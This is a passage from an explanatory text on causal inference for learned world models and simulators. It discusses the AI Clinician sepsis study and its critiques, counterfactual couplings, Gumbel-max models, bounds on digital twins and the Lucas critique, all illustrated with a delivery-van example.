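The resulting strategy used less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had. Komorowski and colleagues tested it on the records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. Patients there had been on vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with the 30% that would have followed from the system's advice. They estimated a median value of 84.5 for the system's strategy and 56.9 for the doctors', on a scale from −100 to 100. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

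If a doctor asked this system why it recommended a vasopressor instead of more fluid, a rerun would force the fluid and compare the expected scores. But the counts in T show what happened to patients whose doctors chose each treatment. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that patients need vasopressors when fluids alone can't maintain their blood pressure, and that more than 40% of patients in this condition die in hospital. The 48 variables capture part of this difference in severity. Like the weather in the dispatchers' logs, other details can affect both the choice of treatment and the outcome, including anything else a doctor noticed at the bedside and anything lost when thousands of situations were grouped into 750 states.

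Confounding by severity would make vasopressors look harmful, yet the system recommended more of them, so this confounding cannot fully explain its advice. Other hidden factors could make vasopressors look better than they are, for example if better-staffed units started them earlier. The low mortality among patients who received the recommended doses is also weak evidence for the advice. Doctors may give unusual doses because a patient is unusually ill, and mortality would then rise with distance from the recommended dose even if the dose made no difference.

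To estimate the value of a strategy that no doctor had followed, Komorowski and colleagues weighted the records much as the firm could weight its trips. The weight of a patient's record is a product over all the steps,

w = Πₜ π_AI(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctor(aₜ | sₜ),

where each π is the probability that the system or the doctors would choose the recorded treatment in that state. They let the system's strategy take its recommended action 99% of the time and any of the others 1% of the time in total. If that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 treatments, and the doctors were equally likely to choose either treatment, a single disagreement makes the weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would. The estimate therefore depends mostly on patients whose doctors happened to agree with the system at nearly every step. It also requires the doctors' probabilities to depend only on the recorded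 state.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) built their own model from 5,366 patients and found that giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' actual treatment in most of their runs. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug score comes from the healthiest patients, because the weighting discards anyone who received a drug. They argued that if the same bias strongly affected their own system, the system would mostly recommend no treatment, which it does not.

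This explains the high score for giving no drugs, but it also means that at least one of the two conditions failed. Either the states miss part of the severity, or too few severely ill patients went without drugs to show what happens to them. In both cases, the method gave a good score to a strategy that nobody would want to use. The system still recommends drugs, so this bias doesn't completely determine its advice, but it could still affect the estimate of 84.5.

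Jeter and colleagues also asked how well the learned transitions fit the data. In response, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients treated according to the doctors' own strategy. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, close to the real figure of 22.5%. But simulating the old choices can't reveal an error that only matters when the choices change. The delivery firm's model would pass the same kind of test, even though it ranks the roads wrongly. If half the vans go each way, it predicts an average trip of 0.5 × 42.4 + 0.5 × 57.6 = 50 minutes, which is exactly the average in the logs.

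According to the reply's figures on overlap, in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of patients had received the treatment the system recommends. In the other 237, the recommendation relies on 5% of patients or fewer.

Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device and called for tests on new patients. Later studies have examined how such advice affects doctors. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the system's suggestions in 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave critical care physicians advice from an AI system and judged their decisions by experts' ratings of each combination of treatments. Better agreement with experts would be useful, but it doesn't show that more patients would survive.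 The study also used past records to estimate the value of the recommended treatments. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, lists both causal methods and reinforcement learning as ways to learn a fluid strategy.

### Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. A sequence model trained on records of people's actions can also act by generating the next action itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) shows that such a model can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about things it has not observed.

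Suppose the firm trains one on daily records that contain the road, whether the dispatcher warned the customer of a delay, and the travel time. Dispatchers warned customers on every bad day and on no others. The model has no access to the weather, so on a new morning it imitates the logs and picks either road with equal probability. In the logs, 90% of South trips were on bad days, so if the model picks South, it warns the customer with 90% probability. But it chose South at random, so the chance of a bad day is still 50%. Once it has issued the warning, it will predict a 60-minute trip with near certainty, whatever the weather, because every South trip with a warning in the logs took that long.

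Bayes' rule shows the mistake. If o stands for what the model observes after its action, then

P(c | a, o) ∝ P(c) P(a | c) P(o | a, c), but P(c | do(a), o) ∝ P(c) P(o | a, c).

The factor P(a | c) applies when a dispatcher who has seen the conditions chooses the road, but not when the model chooses it. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions while still letting it learn from what it observes. For example, if the van crawls along the first few kilometres, the model should infer that the day is probably bad.

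Reruns can go wrong in the same way. If a user forces the South road by writing "South" into the record, the model predicts 57.6 minutes, as though a dispatcher had seen the weather and chosen South. The problem shrinks if the model learns from trips on which it chose the road itself, because those choices did not depend on the hidden conditions.

### What robust agents must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) seems to offer some reassurance. It proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment. These changes are interventions on the factors that affect the outcome, such as making bad days more common. The closer the agent's decisions are to optimal, the more accurate its causal model must be.

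The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. If an agent always picks the road that is faster on average, even after someone changes the roads, a researcher can add a delay to South and increase it until the agent switches to North. A switch once the delay exceeds four minutes shows that South was four minutes faster. Repeating the test with only bad days or only ordinary days would give the difference in each condition. Lowering the model's estimate for South until the planner switches follows the same logic but reveals only what the model predicts.

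The theorem establishes what an agent must have learned if it performs well, but not that training on logs will produce such an agent. The firm's planner already loses four minutes a day before anyone changes the roads, so its choices don't meet the theorem's condition. An agent that performs well in a few tests may not meet it either. The main result also covers decisions that are simpler than most plans, because the action affects the agent's score but not the other variables in the environment.

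The theorem doesn't guarantee that a rerun is right, even for an agent that meets the condition. An agent that doesn't plan with its simulator, such as the one in the COViz videos, could have learned the right causal relationships even if the simulator was fitted to confounded data.

### Interventions that can happen in more than one way

A rerun can set a variable to any value, but in the real world someone has to produce that value by some means. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) argue that the effect of body weight on survival is not well defined until someone specifies how the weight would change. A person can lose ten kilograms through exercise, a diet, surgery or smoking, and these have different effects on health. A model that predicts survival from weight gives a single answer for "ten kilograms lighter", which mixes all the ways lighter people in the data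 came to weigh less, including illness. Measuring more confounders would not show which of these changes the user means.

Estimating effects from records requires what researchers call consistency. If a record shows that someone took action a, the recorded outcome must be Y(a), the outcome that the question is about. Consistency fails if "a" covers several actions in the records and the user means only one of them.

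The query "remove the car" in Gyevnár and colleagues' AXIS has the same difficulty. On a real road, the car's driver could have stayed at home, turned off at the previous junction or stopped on the hard shoulder, and each would leave the other drivers in a different position. In their lane-change example, removing vehicle 1 had the same effect as keeping it from merging, so the choice between them didn't matter there. Running several versions is an easy way to check whether it matters in other cases.

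Planning models usually define their actions more clearly than "lower the patient's weight", but a definition can still be too broad. The AI Clinician converts doses of five vasopressor drugs into equivalent doses of one of them and records only the highest dose in each four-hour step. It also adds together fluid given quickly and fluid given slowly. A doctor who follows its advice has to choose a drug and a rate, but the model's prediction averages over earlier doctors' choices. "Send the van South" was too broad in the same way, because it didn't specify whether the van had to stay on that road.

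### Testing a simulator against records

Even if the action is well defined, users need a way to check what a simulator predicts for it. Cornish and colleagues study this problem for digital twins, which are simulators that predict how a real process will respond to actions. They call a twin correct if, for any starting data and any sequence of actions, its outputs have the same distribution as the real outcomes would if someone imposed those actions.

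Past records alone can't prove that a twin is correct, however many there are. In the delivery example, the van went North on 500 of the 1,000 days, and the logs don't record how long South would have taken on those days. Two worlds that differ only in those 500 missing times would produce identical logs but different averages for do(South), so we can't tell from the logs which world is real. Proving the twin correct would require an extra assumption, such as no hidden confounding.

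Records can still show that a twin is wrong, because the missing values have limits. Suppose every trip takes between 30 and 90 minutes. The average for forced South trips must then lie between

0.5 × 57.6 + 0.5 × 30 = 43.8 and 0.5 × 57.6 + 0.5 × 90 = 73.8 minutes.

A simulator that predicts 40 minutes is wrong, regardless of what the dispatchers knew about the weather. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. The width of the interval is the range of possible values times the share of cases in which people took a different action, which here is 60 × 0.5 = 30 minutes.

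For a long sequence of treatments, few patients will have received exactly the sequence in question, so the bounds become very wide. Cornish and colleagues narrow them by looking at subgroups, such as older patients whose blood pressure stayed low after the first treatment. This creates a difficulty: if a patient's treatment departed from the sequence early on, nobody knows whether she would have stayed in the subgroup. Their solution is to let N be the number of steps for which her treatment followed the sequence, and to check whether she belongs to the subgroup only up to step N. They prove that the true average Q still lies between the resulting bounds, whose width is given by

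(Q_up − Q_lo) / (y_up − y_lo) = 1 − P(treatment followed the whole sequence | in the subgroup up to step N),

where y_lo and y_up are the lowest and highest possible values of the outcome. They also show that no method can improve on these bounds without further assumptions.

Cornish and colleagues tested the method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They used records of the first four hours in intensive care for 11,677 sepsis patients, taken from the same Boston database that Komorowski and colleagues used. Records from 583 patients were used to choose the comparisons, and those from the other 11,094 were used to test them, along with 26,115 simulated patient histories. Each hypothesis stated that Pulse's average for some quantity, in a certain subgroup after certain treatments, was at least the lower bound or at most the upper bound. To get limits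 for the missing values, Cornish and colleagues cut off each measurement at the 20th and 80th percentiles of the records used to choose that comparison.

They rejected 85 of 1,442 hypotheses, with at most a 5% chance of any false rejection. With Manski's original bounds, they rejected 22 of 690. Most of the 85 concerned blood levels of chloride (24), sodium (21) and potassium (13), or skin temperature (10). Pulse's values were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose.

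A developer could use these results to decide what to fix, but they don't show what caused the rejections. Cornish and colleagues could start Pulse with seven of each patient's recorded values, including age, heart rate and blood pressure, and Pulse set the other ten to defaults. In the paper's tables, 83 of the 85 rejections concern quantities that started from a default, so unrealistic starting values may be the cause, rather than the simulated response to treatment. The treatments also differed slightly, because each treatment level in the records covers a range of doses, while the simulated patients always received the median dose for that level.

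The other 1,357 hypotheses don't count as successes for Pulse. There were no rejections for heart rate, which could mean that the simulator is right, the bounds were too wide, or there were too few patients. The number of rejections also depends on the statistical method, and a less cautious method gave 281.

Comparing the simulator directly with the records can mislead. Cornish and colleagues show one case in which Pulse's values for blood bicarbonate were close to the recorded average but outside the bounds in the first hour, and another in which they were further from the average but inside the bounds throughout. With the brake pads, a twin that modelled only cars with new pads would match the fleet's data on hard braking, while a correct twin would not.

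The test has a serious gap for learned world models, because a model that reproduces the logs perfectly can never fail it. The logs are always compatible with a world without hidden confounding, and in that world the model would be right. The firm's figure of 57.6 minutes for South lies well inside the interval from 43.8 to 73.8, and its 42.4 minutes for North lies inside the interval from 36.2 to 66.2. Pulse could fail the test because nobody had fitted it to these records.

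The firm needs trips on which the conditions did not influence the choice of road to discover that South is faster. It could choose the road by tossing a coin each morning. The average times would then approach 52 minutes for North and 48 for South. Times on each road have a standard deviation of 12 minutes, so after about 144 mornings the expected four-minute difference would be twice its standard error.

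## What would have happened in the same event

Suppose the firm has tossed its coin every morning for long enough to know that the North road takes 52 minutes on average and the South road 48. If the dispatcher asks how long South will take tomorrow, 48 minutes is a good answer. Yesterday the coin came up North, and the trip took 64 minutes. If she asks how long South would have taken yesterday, 48 may be wrong even as an average, because the slow trip is evidence about conditions that morning, which may have affected South too.

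Her question about yesterday concerns an individual counterfactual, which is what would have happened in one particular event if the action had been different but the hidden factors had been the same. A hidden factor is anything that affects the outcome but isn't among the model's inputs, such as ice, a road closure or luck.

### Inferring the hidden factor from the outcome

Pearl answers such questions in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. The steps require an equation t = f(a, u) that gives the travel time t for each road a and each value of the hidden factor u.

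1. Abduction: work out from yesterday's trip which values of u are likely, P(u | North, 64 minutes).
2. Action: change the road to South and leave u alone.
3. Prediction: calculate f(South, u).

A forecast for tomorrow skips the first step and averages over every value that u might take.

Suppose bad days slow both roads. If u is 1 on bad days and 0 on ordinary ones, then f(North, u) = 40 + 24u and f(South, u) = 36 + 24u. A North trip of 64 minutes means u was 1, so South would have taken 60 minutes.

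The firm doesn't record the conditions, though, and a different account fits its trial equally well. Perhaps one road is congested each morning and the other is clear. Here u is 1 when North is congested and 0 when South is, so f(North, u) is still 40 + 24u, but f(South, u) = 36 + 24(1 − u). Yesterday's trip again means that u was 1, so South would have taken 36 minutes.

| Hidden factor | South yesterday | Time saved by South |
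|---|---|---|
| Bad conditions that slow both roads | 60 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Which of the two roads is congested | 36 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Separate, unrelated conditions on each road | 36 or 60, on average 48 | 16 minutes on average |

In all three cases, North takes 40 minutes on half of all mornings and 64 on the other half, and South takes 36 or 60 equally often. The trial records only one road's time each morning, so even another thousand mornings would not show the firm the coupling, the rule for which South time goes with a given North time on the same morning.

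An ordinary rerun would predict South's average time, 48 minutes. Comparing that with yesterday's actual 64-minute trip on North, the dispatcher might conclude that South would have saved 16 minutes. But only 4 of those minutes are South's average advantage (52 − 48). The other 12 are how much slower yesterday's trip was than an average North trip (64 − 52). If bad days slow both roads equally, South would also have taken 12 minutes longer than usual, and would have saved only 4.

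### Why a better model doesn't settle it

*Counterfactual World Models* proves that the problem is general. A world model can match the observed transitions perfectly, however much data it has learned from, and still not determine the coupling between the outcomes of different actions. In the simplest example, action A produces a number U that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Action B could follow either of two rules, always producing U or always producing 1 − U. B's outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under both rules, so the data look the same. But if A gave 0.9, B would have given 0.9 under the first rule and 0.1 under the second.

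A model that generates outcomes from random noise seems to let a user work out what would have happened in the same event under a different action. The model draws a noise value and turns it into an outcome with a function T_A for action A or T_B for action B. If the functions are invertible, the user can recover the noise behind an outcome y observed under A and apply T_B to it, which gives T_B(T_A⁻¹(y)).

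The proof shows that the recovered noise has no fixed meaning across actions. For each action, take a relabelling G of the noise values that leaves their overall distribution unchanged, such as swapping u for 1 − u. A model that uses T_A∘G_A and T_B∘G_B produces the same outcomes with the same frequencies as before, so no test on observed transitions can tell it from the original. Its answer to the counterfactual question, however, is now

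T_B∘G_B∘G_A⁻¹∘T_A⁻¹(y).

If both actions have the same relabelling, the two middle terms cancel. Otherwise, the answer can change. In the two-road example, replacing u with 1 − u on South alone changes a model where bad days slow both roads into one where congestion is on one road or the other. Only a system without randomness avoids this problem, because it has nothing to relabel.

The paper also proves that some error is unavoidable in the worst case, even for someone who knows the exact distribution of outcomes for every action. The dispatcher's safest guess is 48 minutes, which is off by 12 minutes in either of the first two worlds in the table. Any other guess would be off by more than 12 minutes in one of them.

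*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) recovers the noise in this way from diffusion models, which generate an outcome by gradually removing noise. The paper proves that the resulting counterfactuals can be exact even if the model has the wrong distribution for the noise. "Exact" means correct for one causal model that fits the process, which need not be the causal model of the real process.

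### Reusing a random seed

A simulator's random draws follow from a starting number called the seed. People often rerun a simulation with the same seed to keep luck the same in both runs. This fixes a coupling between the runs, but which coupling it fixes depends on how the programmer turned random numbers into outcomes.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible outcomes.

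| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A common way to program this is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per outcome, each as wide as that outcome's probability, and see where a random number falls. Suppose the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and the number is 0.3. The action taken then leads to outcome 2, and the alternative, with the same number, leads to outcome 3. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the action taken would still lead to outcome 2, but the alternative would lead to outcome 4. Both programs give every outcome the right probability, so no data can show which order is correct.

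A shared seed is justified if each random number stands for something real that the action doesn't affect. If one number sets the day's weather, and the equations for both roads use that weather, then the same seed gives both runs the same weather. The justification comes from knowing how weather affects the roads. The program must also use each random number for the same purpose in both runs. If the South route needs an extra number for a level crossing, every later number in that run will be used for something else.

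A shared seed needs no such justification for comparing averages, because the average difference is the same under any coupling. The coupling changes only the noise. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) shows that pairing the runs multiplies the variance of the comparison by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the paired outcomes. If a simulator draws each road's conditions separately, the difference between the roads has a standard deviation of 17 minutes. If a shared seed makes both roads slow together, South is 4 minutes faster in every pair, so a single pair gives the exact average difference. If the seed makes one road slow whenever the other is fast, the standard deviation rises to 24 minutes.

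### Gumbel-max models

Oberst and Sontag object to the answer of outcome 3 in their example. The alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before, so it seems odd that switching would have turned a 2 into a 3. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability to rule this out. If outcome i happened, the alternative could have led to outcome j only if

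p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ,

where p is the probability under the action taken and p′ the probability under the alternative. Outcome j must have gained more, in proportion, than the outcome that happened.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. For each outcome j, it draws a random number gⱼ from the Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the largest log pⱼ + gⱼ happens. To answer a counterfactual question, a program samples sets of these numbers that would have produced the observed outcome. It then keeps the numbers fixed, replaces p with p′, and checks which outcome now has the largest sum. In the four-outcome example, the result would still have been outcome 2 with a probability of about 77%, and otherwise outcome 4.

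Stability is a reasonable condition, but Oberst and Sontag state that no data can distinguish this model from others with the same probabilities. Its answer also depends on how the planning model labels the outcomes, because the labels determine the coupling between the two roads. If the outcomes are "fast" and "slow", each with probability one half on either road, a slow North trip implies a slow South trip of 60 minutes. If they are "congestion on North" and "congestion on South", the same method gives 36 minutes. If they are numbers of minutes, the two roads have no outcome in common, so yesterday's trip gives no information about South, and the average is 48 minutes.

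A questionable coupling can still help find mistakes in a model. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a treatment strategy on their records, but hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. Two standard methods rated the strategy as better than the simulated doctors, when it was much worse. The average over counterfactual histories was also too optimistic, but the counterfactual method linked each prediction to a particular patient. In 10% of the histories, the patient died and the model predicted that the new strategy would most likely have saved them.

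An expert could check such a claim against the patient's full record. In Oberst and Sontag's example, the strategy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge because glucose wasn't one of its inputs. The expert can find this mistake in the record even if the coupling is wrong, because they use the counterfactual only to decide where to look. Oberst and Sontag created the flaw themselves, so the example doesn't show how often experts would find one they didn't know about.

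In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) rely more heavily on the coupling. They start from a sequence of decisions that turned out badly, such as a course of treatment, and look for the best alternative that differs from it in at most k actions. An ordinary planning model doesn't determine how a particular past case would have gone, so they add the Gumbel-max assumption to get an answer.

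Their program works backwards from the end of the sequence. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward from state s with r steps left and at most c changes allowed. It is the larger of two values:

- R(s, aₜ) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, aₜ) h(s′, r − 1, c), for keeping the recorded action aₜ
- R(s, a) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1), for the best other action a

R is the reward for a step, and the sums run over possible next states s′. An ordinary planning model would use the same probabilities P for every patient, but Pₜ takes account of what happened to this patient at step t. An explanation that a different decision in the third session would probably have helped depends on Gumbel-max for that probability.

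### Bounds over every compatible model

Instead of choosing one coupling, researchers can calculate the range of answers that all possible couplings give. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, do this for planning models with a finite number of states. They treat each value of the hidden factor as a complete list of what would happen under every action. For the two roads there are four lists: both fast, both slow, only North slow, and only South slow. The trial limits how common each list can be. If North is slow on a share p_N of mornings and South on a share p_S, then

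max(0, p_N + p_S − 1) / p_N ≤ P(South slow | North slow) ≤ min(p_N, p_S) / p_N.

With both shares at one half, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, so South's expected time yesterday was between 36 and 60 minutes. North took 64 minutes, so South would have been faster in every compatible world. If North had taken 40 minutes, the dispatcher could not have told which road would have been faster.

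A model with 10 states and 2 actions has 10²⁰ lists, so Lally and colleagues derived formulas that give the bounds without a search. The bounds are often as wide as possible, and over several steps they quickly become useless. To narrow them, Lally and colleagues assume counterfactual stability and a second condition, monotonicity. Monotonicity means that observing an outcome can't make it less likely under the alternative, and can't make an outcome that was possible but didn't happen more likely.

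Gumbel-max models can violate monotonicity. In one small example, an outcome had a probability of 0.6 under the alternative action. It could have happened under the action taken but didn't, yet Gumbel-max raised its probability under the alternative to 0.65. Without assumptions, the bounds for this outcome run from 0 to 1. Adding both assumptions narrows them to exactly 0.6 with the same data, so all of the precision comes from the assumptions.

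Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, also account for the uncertainty that comes from estimating probabilities from limited data. In their example, a model learned from patient records implies that a different dose at one step would have prevented a bad outcome. Another model that fits the records about as well may imply that the outcome would have happened anyway. They therefore look for the smallest set of changed actions that would have improved the result in every model consistent with the data. They also confirm that stability and monotonicity have no effect when the two actions share no possible outcomes, as when one road takes 40 or 64 minutes and the other takes 36 or 60.

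The firm can narrow its range without either assumption, because it still has the logs from before the coin tosses. If the mix of days hasn't changed, the trial implies that North was slow on about 500 of those 1,000 days. The dispatchers sent vans North on 50 of those slow days, so the other 450 must be among the 500 days when they chose South. South was also slow on 450 of the days when they chose it. Both roads must therefore have been slow on at least 400 of those days, so South is slow on at least 80% of the mornings when North is.

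So on a morning like yesterday, South would have taken between 55.2 and 60 minutes on average and saved between 4 and 8.8 minutes. The dispatchers' unrecorded knowledge of the weather made the logs misleading about averages, but it helps in estimating what would have happened on such a morning. Lally and colleagues credit Li and Pearl with general bounds that combine the two kinds of data.

Sending two vans on the same morning, one on each road, would be more direct. If the North van takes 64 minutes and the South van 36, bad conditions can't always slow both roads. Repeating this on a few mornings would show how delays on the two roads are related, provided the second van doesn't affect the first.

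### Adding the surprise to the prediction

*Counterfactual World Models* proposes a simple rule for physical systems. It takes what happened and adds the difference that the model predicts between the two actions:

ŷ(B) = y(A) + μ(B) − μ(A),

where y(A) is the observed outcome and μ is the model's average prediction for each action. For the roads this gives 64 + 48 − 52 = 60 minutes. Another way to read the formula is that the residual, the 12 minutes by which yesterday's trip exceeded the prediction, carries over to the other road.

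The rule is exact if changing the action has the same effect whatever the hidden factor is. When bad days slow both roads, switching to South saves 4 minutes every day. When one road is congested each morning, switching either saves 28 minutes or costs 20, and the rule's answer of 60 is 24 minutes too high. The paper measures this dependence with the ratio

ρ = Var(y(B) − y(A)) / Var(y(B)),

which is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second. With accurate average predictions, the rule does better than ignoring the outcome only when ρ is below 1.

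Mechanics gives a reason to expect a small ρ over short times. Consider a boat that heads in some direction while an unseen current pushes it. After a short time h, its position is

s + h[v(s, a) + b(s, u)] + terms of order h²,

where v is the motion due to the heading a and b the motion due to the current u. A different heading changes v but not b. The current can act differently on the boat only because the new heading has taken it into different water. The distance between the two positions is proportional to h, and the current acts on that difference for a time h, so the resulting error is proportional to h². The variation due to the current is itself proportional to h. As a share of the variance, what the rule leaves unexplained is therefore also of order h², and halving the time step cuts it to about a quarter. The paper proves that no method with the same information can improve on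 this rate for all such systems.

The experiments used images from simulators, which can replay the same disturbance under another action to show the true counterfactual outcome. On four tasks, involving a robot hand, a ball and cup, a robot arm and a container of liquid, an ordinary world model explained 38–46% of the variance in these outcomes. With the residual added, the same model explained 86–96%. A predictor given the exact simulator but not the disturbance explained 49–51%. With the residual from a different event, the model explained 6% or less, so the improvement comes from what happened in the event itself.

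These tests suited the method. The main disturbances were offsets, such as an error in a motor's target position, which add to the effect of the command. The researchers also made the disturbances large enough to cause about half the variance, which leaves a lot for the residual to explain. The highest scores required a program trained on labelled examples to read physical quantities, such as joint angles, from the image data. Without those labels, scores ranged from 73% to 94%. For an underwater vehicle, reaching 90–94% took sixteen times as much data.

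The paper also reports cases where the rule fails. If a worn motor delivers only a fraction of each command, the size of the error depends on the command, and adding the residual lowered the score from 41–42% to 11% or less. Collisions are another problem, because a slightly different push may miss an object. The rule did worse than ignoring the outcome for the speed of a block pushed by a robot, even with perfect average predictions. When applied directly to pixels, the rule leaves a dark mark and a blurred copy of the boat instead of moving the boat.

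Past data can reveal some of these failures in advance. If outcomes vary more under one action than under the other, the hidden factor must affect the two differently. But equal variation doesn't show that the rule is safe, because travel times vary equally on the two roads whether the rule works or is 24 minutes off. The dispatcher can't rely on the mechanical argument either, since a 40 km drive isn't a short step and traffic doesn't act like a current. To justify answering 60, she would have to know that the weather affects both roads.

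### When averages are enough

One could object that a planner doesn't need any of this. Tomorrow's hidden factor is unknown when the van leaves, so a firm that wants the shortest average trip should choose South, whatever the coupling. Work by Kim and colleagues supports this objection. They train an agent by comparing the reward it received with what other actions would have earned under the same randomness, which separates the effect of the action from luck. Several causal models may fit the same process, but Kim and colleagues point out that any of them will do for this purpose. The training signal is correct on average with each of them, and a poor choice of model can only make it noisier.

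Yang and colleagues reply that averages show how much a switch helps overall but not how often it does harm. Moving all deliveries from North to South never makes a trip slower if bad days slow both roads. It makes a quarter of trips slower if the roads' conditions are unrelated, and half of them, by 20 minutes each, if exactly one road is congested each morning. Yang and colleagues' planner rejects changes that are too likely to do harm. A firm that cares only about arrival times could ignore how often a change does harm, but a doctor considering a new treatment might not.

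The planner needs a coupling to estimate harm, and Yang and colleagues accept that past data don't determine which coupling is correct. They train their model to infer the same physical situation whichever action it considers. This makes the model consistent, but a wrong coupling can be consistent too. A coupling that maps 64 minutes on North to 36 on South and back to 64 is as consistent as one that maps 64 to 60 on South and back.

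Questions of blame concern a particular event. Oberst and Sontag mention medical malpractice, where a claimant has to show that the injury would not have happened but for the doctor's mistake. Suppose yesterday's parcel was due within 50 minutes and arrived late by North. If bad days slow both roads, it would have been late by South too, and the choice of road didn't cause the delay. If only North was congested, South would have delivered it on time. South's average of 48 minutes is within the deadline, but it doesn't show that this parcel would have arrived on time, because no South trip takes 48 minutes.

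Knowing the outcome of one attempt can also improve a second. In *Counterfactual World Models*, a program saw the result of one action and had to find the action that would have reached a goal in the same event. With the residual, it succeeded in 35–69% of events, while a planner with a perfect simulator but no knowledge of the outcome succeeded in 14–23%. The residual helped with later steps only if the disturbance persisted. Success over three steps rose from 4–25% to 11–51% with a lasting fault, but hardly changed when each step had a new disturbance. Yesterday's 64 minutes should therefore affect the dispatcher's choice today only if bad mornings tend to follow one another and affect the two roads differently.

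## When other people respond to the changed plan

The averages of 52 minutes for North and 48 for South come from a trial with one van a day. If the firm sends its whole fleet South because of them, it assumes that the road will stay as fast with more vans on it and that everyone else will drive as before. Ordinary reruns rely on the same assumptions, because they change one action and leave the rest of the model alone. This usually does little harm for a single van, but it can reverse the answer when the firm changes a rule that covers many vans.

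### One van or a hundred

Suppose the firm has 100 vans. North takes 52 minutes no matter how many vans use it, while South takes 48 minutes plus 0.1 minutes for each van the firm sends there.

| Vans sent South | Time on South | Saved per van on South | Saved by the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 20 | 50 minutes | 2 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 40 | 52 minutes | 0 | 0 |
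| 100 | 58 minutes | −6 minutes | −600 minutes |

A rerun that moves one van to South and keeps the other 99 on North shows a saving of 3.9 minutes. If 100 dispatchers each asked about their own van, they would all get this answer, and each would be correct. These savings add up to 390 minutes, but if all the dispatchers moved their vans to South, the fleet would lose 600 minutes. To evaluate a rule, the rerun has to change all the decisions the rule covers at the same time. With n vans on South, the fleet saves n(4 − 0.1n) minutes, which is highest at n = 20.

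A model that includes the 0.1 gets this right as long as the 0.1 stays the same. But the 0.1 partly depends on how other people drive, and the firm may have estimated it on mornings when a few vans came through the villages unexpectedly. If 100 vans came at eight o'clock every day, some villagers would leave home earlier, others would switch to the North road, and the council might ban vans from the high street. The trip could then take either more or less than 58 minutes.

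### Lucas's argument about policy

The economist Robert Lucas raised this problem in 1976 for the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. As Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, describes them, these models have the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy, ε a random shock, and θ a set of numbers fitted to past data, like the firm's 0.1. To compare policies, economists changed x and ran the model again with the same θ. Lucas's objection has three premises:

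1. The fitted relations describe decisions by people and firms, such as how much to spend, invest or produce.
2. People base these decisions partly on what they expect to happen, including what they expect the government to do.
3. When the government changes its policy, people's expectations change, and so do the decisions that are best for them.

θ may therefore change with the policy, so a rerun that keeps it fixed can give the wrong answer. Lucas went further and concluded that such comparisons are invalid however well the model fits past data.

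One of his examples concerns inflation. Suppliers see the price of their own goods at once, but they don't immediately know whether all prices are rising. If their price rises more than they expected, they take part of the rise as a sign of higher demand for their goods and produce more. In a simplified form,

output above normal = b × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose b is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2%. A surprise year of 4% inflation raises output by 1%. As long as expectations stay at 2%, the data will consistently show half a point of extra output for each extra point of inflation, and a relation fitted to that data will correctly predict the effect of one surprise. But if the government makes 4% its permanent target, people will come to expect 4%, and the extra output that the relation predicts will disappear.

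Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be. A tax credit for investment makes new equipment cheaper, and firms have more reason to buy now if they expect the credit to end soon. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effect of a credit by implicitly assuming that firms would treat it as permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that typically lasted one year and was then unavailable for five would have about 4.5 times that effect, although he expected a better treatment of delays to reduce the ratio somewhat.

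He still thought the existing models were good at short-term forecasts, and he proposed estimating how θ depends on the policy rule. That approach could work for rules that people know and understand, but he saw no way to predict how they would respond to a series of unannounced decisions.

### How much do fitted relations change?

Lucas's argument shows that θ can change but not by how much. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, describes how Keynesian economists made this reply in the 1970s and 1980s. They rejected the argument as a general principle and investigated whether the problem mattered in practice.

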